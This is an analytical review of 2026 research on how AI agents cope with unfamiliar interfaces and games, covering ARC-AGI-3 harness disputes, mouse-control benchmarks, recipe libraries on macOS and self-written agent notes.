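Both gains are about three times the standard deviation expected from chance. A model that couldn't work out the control rule wouldn't improve this much when told to explore, so some of the original failures must have another cause.

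It is harder to identify the cause, because Lu and colleagues added both sentences at once. If the advice to explore made the difference, GPT-6 Astra had failed to investigate on its own. If the word "egocentric" did, the model had failed to recognise what kind of interface it was using, and extra exploration might not have helped. Testing each sentence separately would have settled this. Either way, Lu and colleagues supplied something that a fully independent agent would have had to find out for itself. The two sentences removed only part of the difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra still failed 78% of the Drag attempts.

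Other researchers have tried separating exploration from the task. *MAP* (2026) reports that exploring systematically first enabled Claude Opus 4.6 to advance through several levels of ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes measuring the quality of exploration on its own. One agent explores for up to 100 steps with no task, then a second, fixed agent attempts tasks with and without the results of that exploration. If the second agent does better with them, the first must have found something useful, even if it might have done the tasks poorly itself.

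### A switch that nobody flips

A maze experiment that requires no precise mouse movements gives independent evidence on exploration. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave models six simple actions, such as turning, stepping forward, picking things up and toggling. Some mazes contained keys and doors of matching colours. Others contained a switch, drawn as a circle on the floor, that opened a gate elsewhere. The models received no explanation of any of these objects.

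Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted 50 mazes, and 6 of the 150 attempts succeeded. The models opened 15 doors. None of the 105 attempts involving a switch and gate succeeded, although in 38 of them the model stood on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate. The models flipped a switch only twice. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models can use a mechanism whose purpose they know from training but don't discover what an unfamiliar one does by experimenting.

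The contrast between keys and switches fits pattern reuse well, but other results complicate that interpretation. In a preliminary round with 15 different mazes, the models solved 27 of 45 attempts when they received a written description of the current state along with the picture, and 5 without the description. This suggests that reading the picture was a major obstacle, and the main experiment used only pictures. Explaining how each mechanism worked didn't help in the preliminary round: the models solved 25 attempts with the explanation and 27 without. If ignorance of the rules had been the main obstacle there, the explanation should have made a clear difference. The researchers didn't repeat that comparison with pictures only.

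The models also responded poorly to evidence that something wasn't working. Claude Opus 4.8 walked into a wall in 91% of the last 30 actions before a failure. It typically wrote less reasoning after a move that changed nothing (234 tokens) than after one that made progress (579 tokens). As with LatentGUIWorld, no people took the test, and the conclusion about discovery depends on a single kind of unfamiliar object.

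### Training a small model to adapt

Lu and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill. They wrote scripts that solved the six tasks by moving the pointer, checking the result, estimating how the interface responds and correcting. They used the scripts to produce 24,000 demonstrations and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on them to create LatentLearner-9B. Its interface separates moving the pointer from pressing and releasing the button, and it receives a new screenshot after every action.

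They also trained two reduced versions to test which components mattered. One used ordinary clicks and complete drags, so the model couldn't look partway through a drag. The other had the finer controls, but its demonstrations contained only one movement before each press or release. They then continued training LatentLearner-9B with reinforcement learning, producing three models, one for each pair of tasks. The last row combines these models.

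| Training | Drag, fixed view | Drag, moving view | Ten-Choice, fixed view | Ten-Choice, moving view | Rotation, inner ring | Rotation, outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete clicks and drags | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Fine controls, single movements | 95.3 | 12.0 | 40.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| LatentLearner-9B | 96.0 | 41.3 | 99.3 | 40.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.7 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 75.3 | 27.3 | 11.3 |

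The model trained on complete drags has almost the same Drag scores as Claude Opus 5, perfect with a fixed view and zero with a moving one. Finer controls help only a little by themselves. Most of the improvement on the moving-view tasks comes from demonstrations in which the script looks and corrects several times.

Success on moving-view Drag rose from 41.3% to 92.0% after reinforcement learning because the model moved the shape more often and placed it more accurately. Before training, it moved the shape in 80 of 150 attempts and succeeded in 62 of them. Afterwards, it moved the shape in 145 attempts and succeeded in 138. At its earlier rate of success once the shape had moved, it would have succeeded in about 112 of those 145 attempts, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from moving the shape more often. That also takes some skill with the moving view, because the model has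 to bring the shape under the pointer before it can pick it up.

A small model's score of 92% doesn't make it a better general agent than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 2%. LatentLearner-9B had 4,000 demonstrations of this task, and each of the later models had 25,600 practice attempts at its pair of tasks. Chollet's formula divides skill by this kind of experience.

### Adaptation or a new stored routine

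The trained model's behaviour depends on what it finds out during an attempt. In all the Ten-Choice pairs and 100 of the 150 Drag pairs, the two versions have the same instructions and look identical at the start, apart from the pointer marker. A model that ignored feedback would do the same thing in both versions and couldn't succeed at both. The model trained on both versions of Drag scores 96.7% and 92.0% on them. In one recorded pair, it begins with the same mouse movement each time. With the fixed view, the pointer lands on the shape and the model presses the button. With the moving view, the shape ends up to one side, so the model moves again before pressing.

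LatentLearner-9B also adjusts the size of its movements. Lu and colleagues divided each mouse movement, measured in the direction of the outline, by the remaining distance. The ideal ratio is 1 ÷ *g*, where *g* is the gain, or 600 ÷ 300 = 2 in the worked example. An agent that always moved the mouse by the remaining distance would have a ratio of 1 whatever the gain, so its ratio would not correlate with the ideal. The correlation between the actual and ideal ratios was 0.610 for LatentLearner-9B and 0.803 after reinforcement learning. These figures cover only the attempts in which the shape moved.

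The published correlation of 0.8 can't show whether the model estimates the gain or has learned two settings and a way to choose between them, because the gains come from two separate bands. If the gains are spread evenly over those bands, a model that only classified each attempt as "slow" or "fast" and applied one fixed multiplier to each class would produce ratios that have a correlation of about 0.94 with the ideal ones.

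The test also uses the same two bands of gain as the training, so the model never faced a gain outside the range it had practised. Lu and colleagues did hold back some shapes, all of the Ten-Choice messages and all of the Rotation pictures, so the model can't have memorised the individual scenes. Testing a gain of 3 would help show whether the model estimates the gain, because an agent that simply re-aims at the outline would double its error with every movement, while one that estimates the gain would only need to make a smaller movement. Reversing the direction in Drag, or using different gains for horizontal and vertical movement, would also help.

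One of the reduced models shows a small sign of doing more than copying its demonstrations. Its Ten-Choice demonstrations always went straight to the right icon and clicked, but in 46 of its 61 successes with the fixed view, the model made between two and ten movements. In one example, it moved to an icon, found the wrong message and tried another. It hadn't copied that search from the demonstrations for this task, although it may have drawn on knowledge from pretraining.

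Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model tries. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that small models trained in unfamiliar environments became slightly more likely to succeed on a single attempt but much less likely to succeed at least once in *k* attempts (pass@*k*). They became slightly more reliable on some problems but tried fewer of the varied approaches that had occasionally solved others. Teaching a model to describe the current state and predict the next one before reinforcement learning raised its success on a box-pushing puzzle from 25.6% to 59.8%. Lu and colleagues report only single-attempt success, so they could have missed a similar narrowing.

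The move-and-look format has also been applied to ordinary software, using a different model trained to locate buttons in screenshots. After reinforcement learning, that model averaged 67.4% over five tests, compared with 66.7% for conventional training. Because it had its own training on buttons, this result tests the format and not whether LatentLearner-9B's skills transfer to ordinary software. Nobody has yet tested LatentLearner-9B on an unfamiliar control from outside the three families, which is the test needed to show whether it has learned a general routine for measuring and correcting.

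## New games without instructions

LatentGUIWorld hid how the mouse behaves but told the agent what to achieve. ARC-AGI-3 also withholds the goal. It is a set of 135 small puzzle games designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. At release, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and researchers disagree about what the rise means.

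### What a player gets

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Players have to find out for themselves what the keys do, which shape they control and what counts as winning. The original instructions given to a model began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest covered only how to reply.

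The designers also removed most of the cues that an interface pattern depends on. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". Players need only basic knowledge, such as that objects collide, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall. To keep the games distinct, the designers judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

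Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition in which programs run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. Secrecy matters because a program can solve known tasks by replaying recorded actions, as happened on OSWorld. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by repeating recorded human play, and ARC Prize refuses to count public scores as progress.

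Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published play records that the average tester scored 48%.

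### One game and its score

The aim of the public game cd82 is to reproduce a target pattern. A player might start by pressing each key once. One key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the way the container is turned determines which side gets painted. A player who has noticed both effects still has to combine them into a plan, turning the container to match the target and then dipping it.

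ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 recorded runs, describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0%. The model had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and had identified the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two.

The scoring compares the agent's moves with a person's. For each level,

level score = (human moves ÷ agent moves)²

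The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves taken by the people who completed it. If there are two middle values, ARC Prize uses the higher one. An agent that takes fewer moves than the baseline can score up to 1.15 on the level. The paper's printed formula would allow 1.32, but its text gives 1.15. Thinking and internal calculation don't count as moves.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, for a total of 21. Suppose the human baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 moves. An agent completes them in 20, 20 and 60 moves and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

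(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 21 = 3 ÷ 21, or about 14%

A second rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 6 ÷ 21, or 29%, so speed on the early levels can't make up for missing the later ones. An agent that finished every level but took twice as many moves as the baseline on each would score 25%.

Very low scores therefore need careful interpretation. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many moves as a human, would score 0.53%, which is about what the best models scored at release.

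### Six months of results

These are ARC Prize's scores on the semi-private games, with what it now calls the Standard harness.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure has been revised since launch, when Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of ten people, and ARC Prize replaced it in April with the more lenient one described above. Because the formula squares the ratio, a baseline 41% higher is enough to double a score.

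ARC Prize also changed the instructions when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting models more explicitly to carry information forward from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither change comes close to explaining a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation had time to test that model at only one level of reasoning effort, so 30.16% may not be its best score.

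Most of the later results are for the public games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists self-reported public scores of 95% to 100% for several systems, including one built on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Banwait's own system runs an open model offline on a single graphics processor and uses a program to turn each grid into a list of objects and their positions. It averaged 59.4% on the public games in one pass and scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, where an early prize-winner scored 1.21. The public and hidden figures use different averages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that public scores are a poor guide to performance on new games.

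### What the second harness adds

The Standard harness lets a model write notes to itself but deletes the model's private reasoning after every move. The model must then reinterpret the game from its notes and the record of past moves. Once that record exceeds 175,000 characters, its oldest part disappears. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most about 40 grids.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part instead of cutting it off, which developers call compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for both:

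| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. The bottom row is hard to explain if retained reasoning is the main benefit, because the model there does no private reasoning and so has none to retain. Keeping a usable record of the game may matter more, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI has published separate scores for the two features.

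OpenAI describes Astra as having saturated the benchmark, citing the 99.9%. It had already argued in July that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent confusion came from the harness, and that tests should use the same settings as customers. ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models under identical, minimal conditions, which the foundation believes should be enough for a future human-level AI. The adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Chollet accepts that company-specific settings create "a potential parity issue", but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as content with this if the settings and costs are clear.

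The adapter's score seems the better guide to what Astra can do, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier and nothing in the adapter explains how to play. Comparisons between models, though, need scores from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

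### Better memory or a better model

Memory can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both models used the same harness. OpenAI's July experiment supports this. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, which is still lower than Astra's score on the harder games without these features. Memory does, however, account for most of the difference between Astra's two scores.

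Some of the model's improvement may be better note-taking, which helps most in a harness that deletes everything except the notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. In one game the model recorded "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing.

The way a harness presents the grid can also affect performance. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of a public game, ls20, using several presentations. Given the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and failed. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. Given a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it finished in 6, compared with about 10 for a person. He concludes that perception, not planning, holds models back. This is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, since it comes from one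 attempt at one level and his own system is built around the idea.

ARC Prize reached nearly the opposite conclusion in its paper. A harness that Duke University researchers had built for a few public games, using the ordinary text format, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize infers that models can read the grids well enough when given the right strategy. Both results could be true of different games. They suggest that the scores below 1% in March understated what those models could do with help, and that this help did not carry over to every new game.

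### Practice on similar games

Earlier models often failed because they reused patterns from older games. ARC Prize's review found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook new games for ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout and scored 0%. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept to that theory and never recovered.

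Astra doesn't fail like this often enough to affect its score much. It may reason better about unfamiliar things, or developers may have since trained their models on so many similar games that exploring a coloured grid is no longer unfamiliar. Keeping the test games hidden stops a model from memorising their solutions, but not from practising on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that such practice happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests in the series. Its evidence includes a reasoning record in which Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had given it the code.

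Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, provides an outside check on Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less usual way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on the genre.

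Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on one odd game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and Opus 5 is its first model developed after the format became public.

Astra's efficiency is hard to interpret. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and it considers this result a milestone. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt credits the model with a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments.

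But a player who has seen a hundred similar games also needs fewer moves to work out the next one. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the experience gained during the game. Opus 5's remark about the rules before its first move shows the problem. A player can't work out a truly unknown rule by reasoning alone before trying anything, so a correct guess must draw on games the model already knows.

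ARC Prize could look into this using its existing estimates of the fewest moves each game takes someone who already understands it. An agent that came close to that minimum the first time it played would have explored very little, and would probably have recognised the game's type. The published comparison uses only the human baseline.

### Twenty games played repeatedly

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) helps to show how far the gains extend, because it uses a different format. It consists of 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or go against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. The games are easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because the player knows the goal and sees a list of possible actions. There is also no grid to interpret. Players get five attempts at each game, or ten at each of the five hardest,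 and can use what they learned in earlier attempts.

The table gives the average best score, the average score over all attempts, and the number of points gained per attempt. All models used the same harness, which lets them write files and run code.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
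| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 3.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

Astra's best score is 19 points above Sol's, so its improvement isn't confined to games on coloured grids. However, Astra and Opus 5 are less than 2 points apart here, whereas Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was twice Opus 5's. The two benchmarks' scales aren't comparable, and the harness may help Opus 5 more. Still, as on Witness, the large lead on ARC-AGI-3 shrinks on a less well-known benchmark.

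Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reach higher scores than any agent. But they selected those people by their best scores, and the average of the top five is below Astra and Opus 5.5. The learning curves differ more clearly. The top player's average was lower than Opus 5.5's, but the player gained more per attempt, so this person must have started well behind and caught up.

The agents learn from experience. Opus 5's scores rose by nearly 3 points per attempt when the researchers gave it the complete record of earlier attempts, and fell by about 1 point per attempt when they erased its memory between attempts. Summaries sometimes did harm. After one failed combination in a game about forging gems, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

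Agents also repeated their actions more, while people tried more varied strategies. The repetition could be efficient reuse, since a player who has found a good strategy has reason to keep using it, and the agents started from higher scores. But in the logs, agents also settled for strategies that only partly worked. The best human players also recovered more often after setbacks, which is harder to explain by the agents' efficient reuse.

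Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts while the rules stay the same. Agents can learn more slowly in these games, and weaker models tend to lose more. Some slowing is natural, since a player can replay the moves that worked when the game doesn't change.

### From a grid to a desktop

ARC Prize compares its games with the unfamiliar websites, dashboards and internal tools that agents will meet at work, and expects agents to fail in the same ways there. The comparison fits one part of the job, since an agent in an unfamiliar program also has to try a control, see what happens, and give up a theory that turns out to be wrong. The mistake with the paint container would do just as much harm in a video editor.

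The two differ greatly in other ways. A common desktop screen has about two million pixels, roughly 500 times the number of cells in an ARC-AGI-3 grid. The model receives the grid as exact text, so it never has to judge where a small button begins. The games wait for each move and always respond in the same way, while a desktop program may load slowly or open a pop-up. On a desktop, the user normally states the goal, and menus and labels provide many hints. An agent that relies on those hints could do well in most new software and badly in these games.

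An example from OpenAI falls somewhere in between. GPT-5.6 Sol, using a computer, beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised that challenge, but the game is a sequel, and many of the original's conventions presumably still apply.

A high score in the games also doesn't mean a model can reliably control a mouse, since Astra failed nearly all its attempts at LatentGUIWorld's moving-view dragging task.

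## What stored knowledge and ready-made recipes contribute

ARC-AGI-3 removes almost everything a player could already know about software. Some desktop agents, by contrast, use a harness that includes written instructions for common tasks. In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such a harness on Apple's macOS and concluded that its lead comes mainly from these instructions. Their detailed scores support that conclusion for some models but not for the best one.

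### Recipes on a Mac

The benchmark has 676 tasks in 25 applications. They come from 169 original tasks, each in four versions that differ in wording and in details such as file names and dates. A script checks the state of the machine at the end of each task.

Fu and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses. The plain agent receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Agent S3 divides the work among several roles, such as a planner and a coder, and can also run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs. OpenClaw adds memory, web search and a library of about 50 recipes, called skills. The recipe for the Reminders app, for example, shows how to list, add and complete reminders with a command-line program, so the agent doesn't need to open the app.

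These are the success rates in per cent. The middle and bottom rows for each model leave out tasks where it was unclear whether a recipe applied.

| Model | Tasks | Plain agent | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 39.2 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| | With a recipe | 55.9 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| | Without a recipe | 16.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 58.4 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| | With a recipe | 67.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
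| | Without a recipe | 45.6 | 41.9 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All | 34.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| | With a recipe | 50.5 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
| | Without a recipe | 13.8 | 37.5 | 43.1 |

On tasks without a recipe, whether OpenClaw beat a plain agent depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with OpenClaw, by 29.4 points on these tasks and 33.5 points on tasks with a recipe. GPT-5.4 did better as a plain agent on tasks without a recipe. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* says OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on these tasks, which is therefore not true for every model. Fu and colleagues point out that OpenClaw fell behind the plain agent for five of eight models on these tasks, but two of the five couldn't produce commands in OpenClaw's format and scored zero on everything, and a third was behind by only 0.6 points.

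The published percentages fit a split of 376 tasks with a recipe, 160 without one, and 140 unclear cases, the tasks that involve several applications. On those counts, Claude solved 233 more tasks in OpenClaw than as a plain agent, 126 of them in the group with recipes. Agent S3, which has no recipes, solved 107 more tasks than the plain agent in that group. So most of the improvement there was possible without recipes, probably because code and AppleScript are quicker and more reliable than clicking.

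Comparing OpenClaw with Agent S3 gives a better estimate of what the recipes add, since both can run code. With Claude, OpenClaw was 5 points ahead where a recipe existed and 3 points behind where none did, a difference of about 8 points. The difference was 13 points with GPT-5.4 and 5 with Gemini. These estimates assume that OpenClaw's other extras, such as web search, help equally whether or not a recipe exists.

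The groups also differ in difficulty. With Claude, the plain agent, which never received a recipe, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one group and 16.2% in the other. A cleaner experiment would run the same tasks in OpenClaw with and without the recipes. The benchmark also suits the recipe library unusually well, because 15 of the 25 applications it tests match a recipe by name, including one for installing more OpenClaw recipes. An office that uses its own software would find fewer matches.

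Even the cleaner experiment would remove only the written knowledge. Claude would keep whatever it learned in training about Reminders and AppleScript, so a small drop in its score could mean that it worked out the steps or that it already knew them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically to operate computers solved 69.2% of the same tasks using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which is within 5 points of Claude in OpenClaw. Here too, training may have given the model a general skill or stored in it much the same information that OpenClaw keeps in text files.

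### Whether agents know too little

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, start from the opposite worry, that agents fail because they don't know enough about interfaces. They wrote 3,483 questions covering 292 applications on six platforms, and they distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

- *Interface knowledge* covers what a control does, what the layout means and what state the program is in, such as whether a button is disabled.
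- *Interaction knowledge* covers the effects of actions, for example whether a file needs a single or a double click.
- *Procedure knowledge* covers the right order of steps and whether a task is finished.

The questions are multiple-choice or yes/no. A red box or dot marks the relevant part of the screenshot, so the model doesn't have to find it. The researchers removed questions that a small model could answer without the screenshot.

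The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly. It scored 95.5% on ordering steps and 84.1% on identifying what controls do, but only 69.5% on judging whether a task was finished and 45.8% on picking the exact details of an action from before-and-after screenshots. The screenshot questions also depend on noticing small differences between pictures, which is hard to call knowledge. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may know more.

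Some failures seem to come from missing knowledge. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, failed certain OSWorld tasks in all 32 attempts. When it had to add a note to a slide, it kept inserting comments or text boxes because it lacked one fact, that the View menu opens a pane for notes. It could do the task once the researchers explained this.

Explanations helped much less across the whole benchmark. UI-TARS solved 24.8% of OSWorld tasks unaided, 28.2% with plans written by people and 30.8% with plans written by o3. If the model mainly lacked procedures, the plans should have helped more, though they may have left out some details it needed.

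Shi and colleagues also turned 39 questions into short tasks. For example, one question asked whether search results were restricted to Japan, and the matching task was to turn on that restriction with a single click. No model completed a task after answering the matching question wrongly, so the researchers describe knowledge as necessary but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weak, because the models also rarely succeeded after answering correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, completing 20% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed none. The result is better evidence that these models couldn't turn correct answers into accurate clicks.

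Training a model to operate interfaces doesn't necessarily improve its knowledge of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the correct result of an action 51.7% of the time, but UI-TARS, which was built on it, did so only 22.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that the score fell because UI-TARS became worse at following the format of the questions. The drop could instead mean that UI-TARS learned what to click without learning what would follow, since an agent that chooses actions for their effects should be good at this question. However, its score for judging whether a task was finished rose from 16.2% to 38.7%.

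### Uncommon movements

An agent may know the right control and still be unable to make the movement it requires. Zhang and colleagues, some of them from Microsoft, gave GPT-5.4 nearly 200 tasks in office work, web use and games, and examined its failures. In office work, the main source of error was acting in the wrong place on the screen. Errors were far more common with complex movements such as dragging and drawing than with simple clicks.

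The team then built a test of 206 such actions that required as little software knowledge as possible. Three people who hadn't written the tasks tried them, and the team removed any that people couldn't do. GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% on spreadsheet tables and 73.7% on ordinary controls, but only 43.8% on text and 47.6% on photographs, where it might have to trace an object's outline.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortage of training examples, which would fit pattern reuse, but complex movements are also harder in themselves. An agent that places each point correctly 90% of the time would get only 59% of five-point outlines right, even if it had practised clicks and outlines equally. Rarity alone does not easily explain the low score on text either. Selecting a sentence or placing the cursor between two words may be rare in training data, which the team describes as dominated by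 clicks on buttons, but it is routine for people and demands unusual precision.

The study separates knowledge of particular programs from skill with the mouse. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 71.1% on an older test of finding controls in professional software and 15.4% on the new one, while GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% and 63.6%. GPT-5.4 then planned each step of the OSWorld tasks while different models chose where to click. With GUI-Owl choosing, the pair solved 37.7% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 alone solved 44.1%. GUI-Owl's large lead on the older test therefore gave it no advantage in complete tasks.

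### Working out what changed

An agent that runs out of stored knowledge has to learn from the screen, which requires it to understand what its last action did. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this with recordings of people using about 15 Linux applications. In one task, a model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. A document might be empty in one, edited in another and saved in the third. In 105 of the 463 cases, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to notice this without being warned.

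Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best result on the ordinary cases, 65.1%. Random guessing without knowing whether there was an intruder would get about 8%. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intruder in 97.1% of the cases that had one, but it also ordered the other two screenshots correctly in only 51.4%. Guessing their order would have given it about 49%, so it recognised which screenshots belonged together but was barely better than chance at ordering them. Telling the models what the user had been trying to do improved intruder detection by 6.9 points on average but made ordering slightly worse.

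Some models defaulted to the easy answer of repeating the order in which they received the pictures. This accounted for 38% to 46% of the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, compared with 13% to 20% for the four commercial models, which is roughly what random errors would produce.

In a second task, models see the screen just before and just after one action and must identify the action. The best model scored 0.96 for clicks, about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. It named the exact key combination in only 46.4% of cases.

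Developers report OSWorld scores above 80% for some of these models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. A model that mostly knew the right steps in advance could reach such scores with a weak grasp of what changes on the screen. But models may also struggle with the ordering task because it gives them less information than they have when operating a desktop. A working agent receives its screenshots in order and has a record of its own actions, whereas the ordering task hides both and uses screenshots that may be minutes apart. Pillai and colleagues don't report how well people do with the same screenshots.

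### An agent that writes its own notes

People supplied the recipes in OpenClaw. In *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a system writes its own recipes by practising before the real task, without changing the underlying models. One model proposes a practice exercise, a second attempts it by writing short programs, and a third inspects the result without seeing the second model's reasoning. The second model then adds what it learned, such as a procedure that worked or a hidden limit of the software, to a set of notes.

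The system first practises on about eight varied exercises, up to four at once. It then works through harder exercises one by one, each chosen in response to the last, until the first model judges that more practice won't help. After that the notes are frozen, and the agent uses them in the real task.

On 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the notes raised the number of tasks solved completely from 31 (37.8%) to 35 (42.7%). The average score with partial credit rose from 72.0% to 79.0%. On a second benchmark with 67 tasks, the system solved 34 with notes and 33 without. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their open models overtook GPT-6 Astra, which had 72.6% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0. But their harness had almost reached that score before any practice, and Astra's figure comes from a different set-up.

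The system learns how an unfamiliar program behaves and uses that knowledge later, as an agent in new software should. But the experiment is a limited test of this ability, because the model that chose the exercises could read the real task, though not its solution. The evidence would be much stronger if the notes also helped with tasks the model hadn't seen when it chose the exercises. And because the system acts through code, its success is little evidence of whether a model can learn to operate an unfamiliar interface with a mouse and keyboard.

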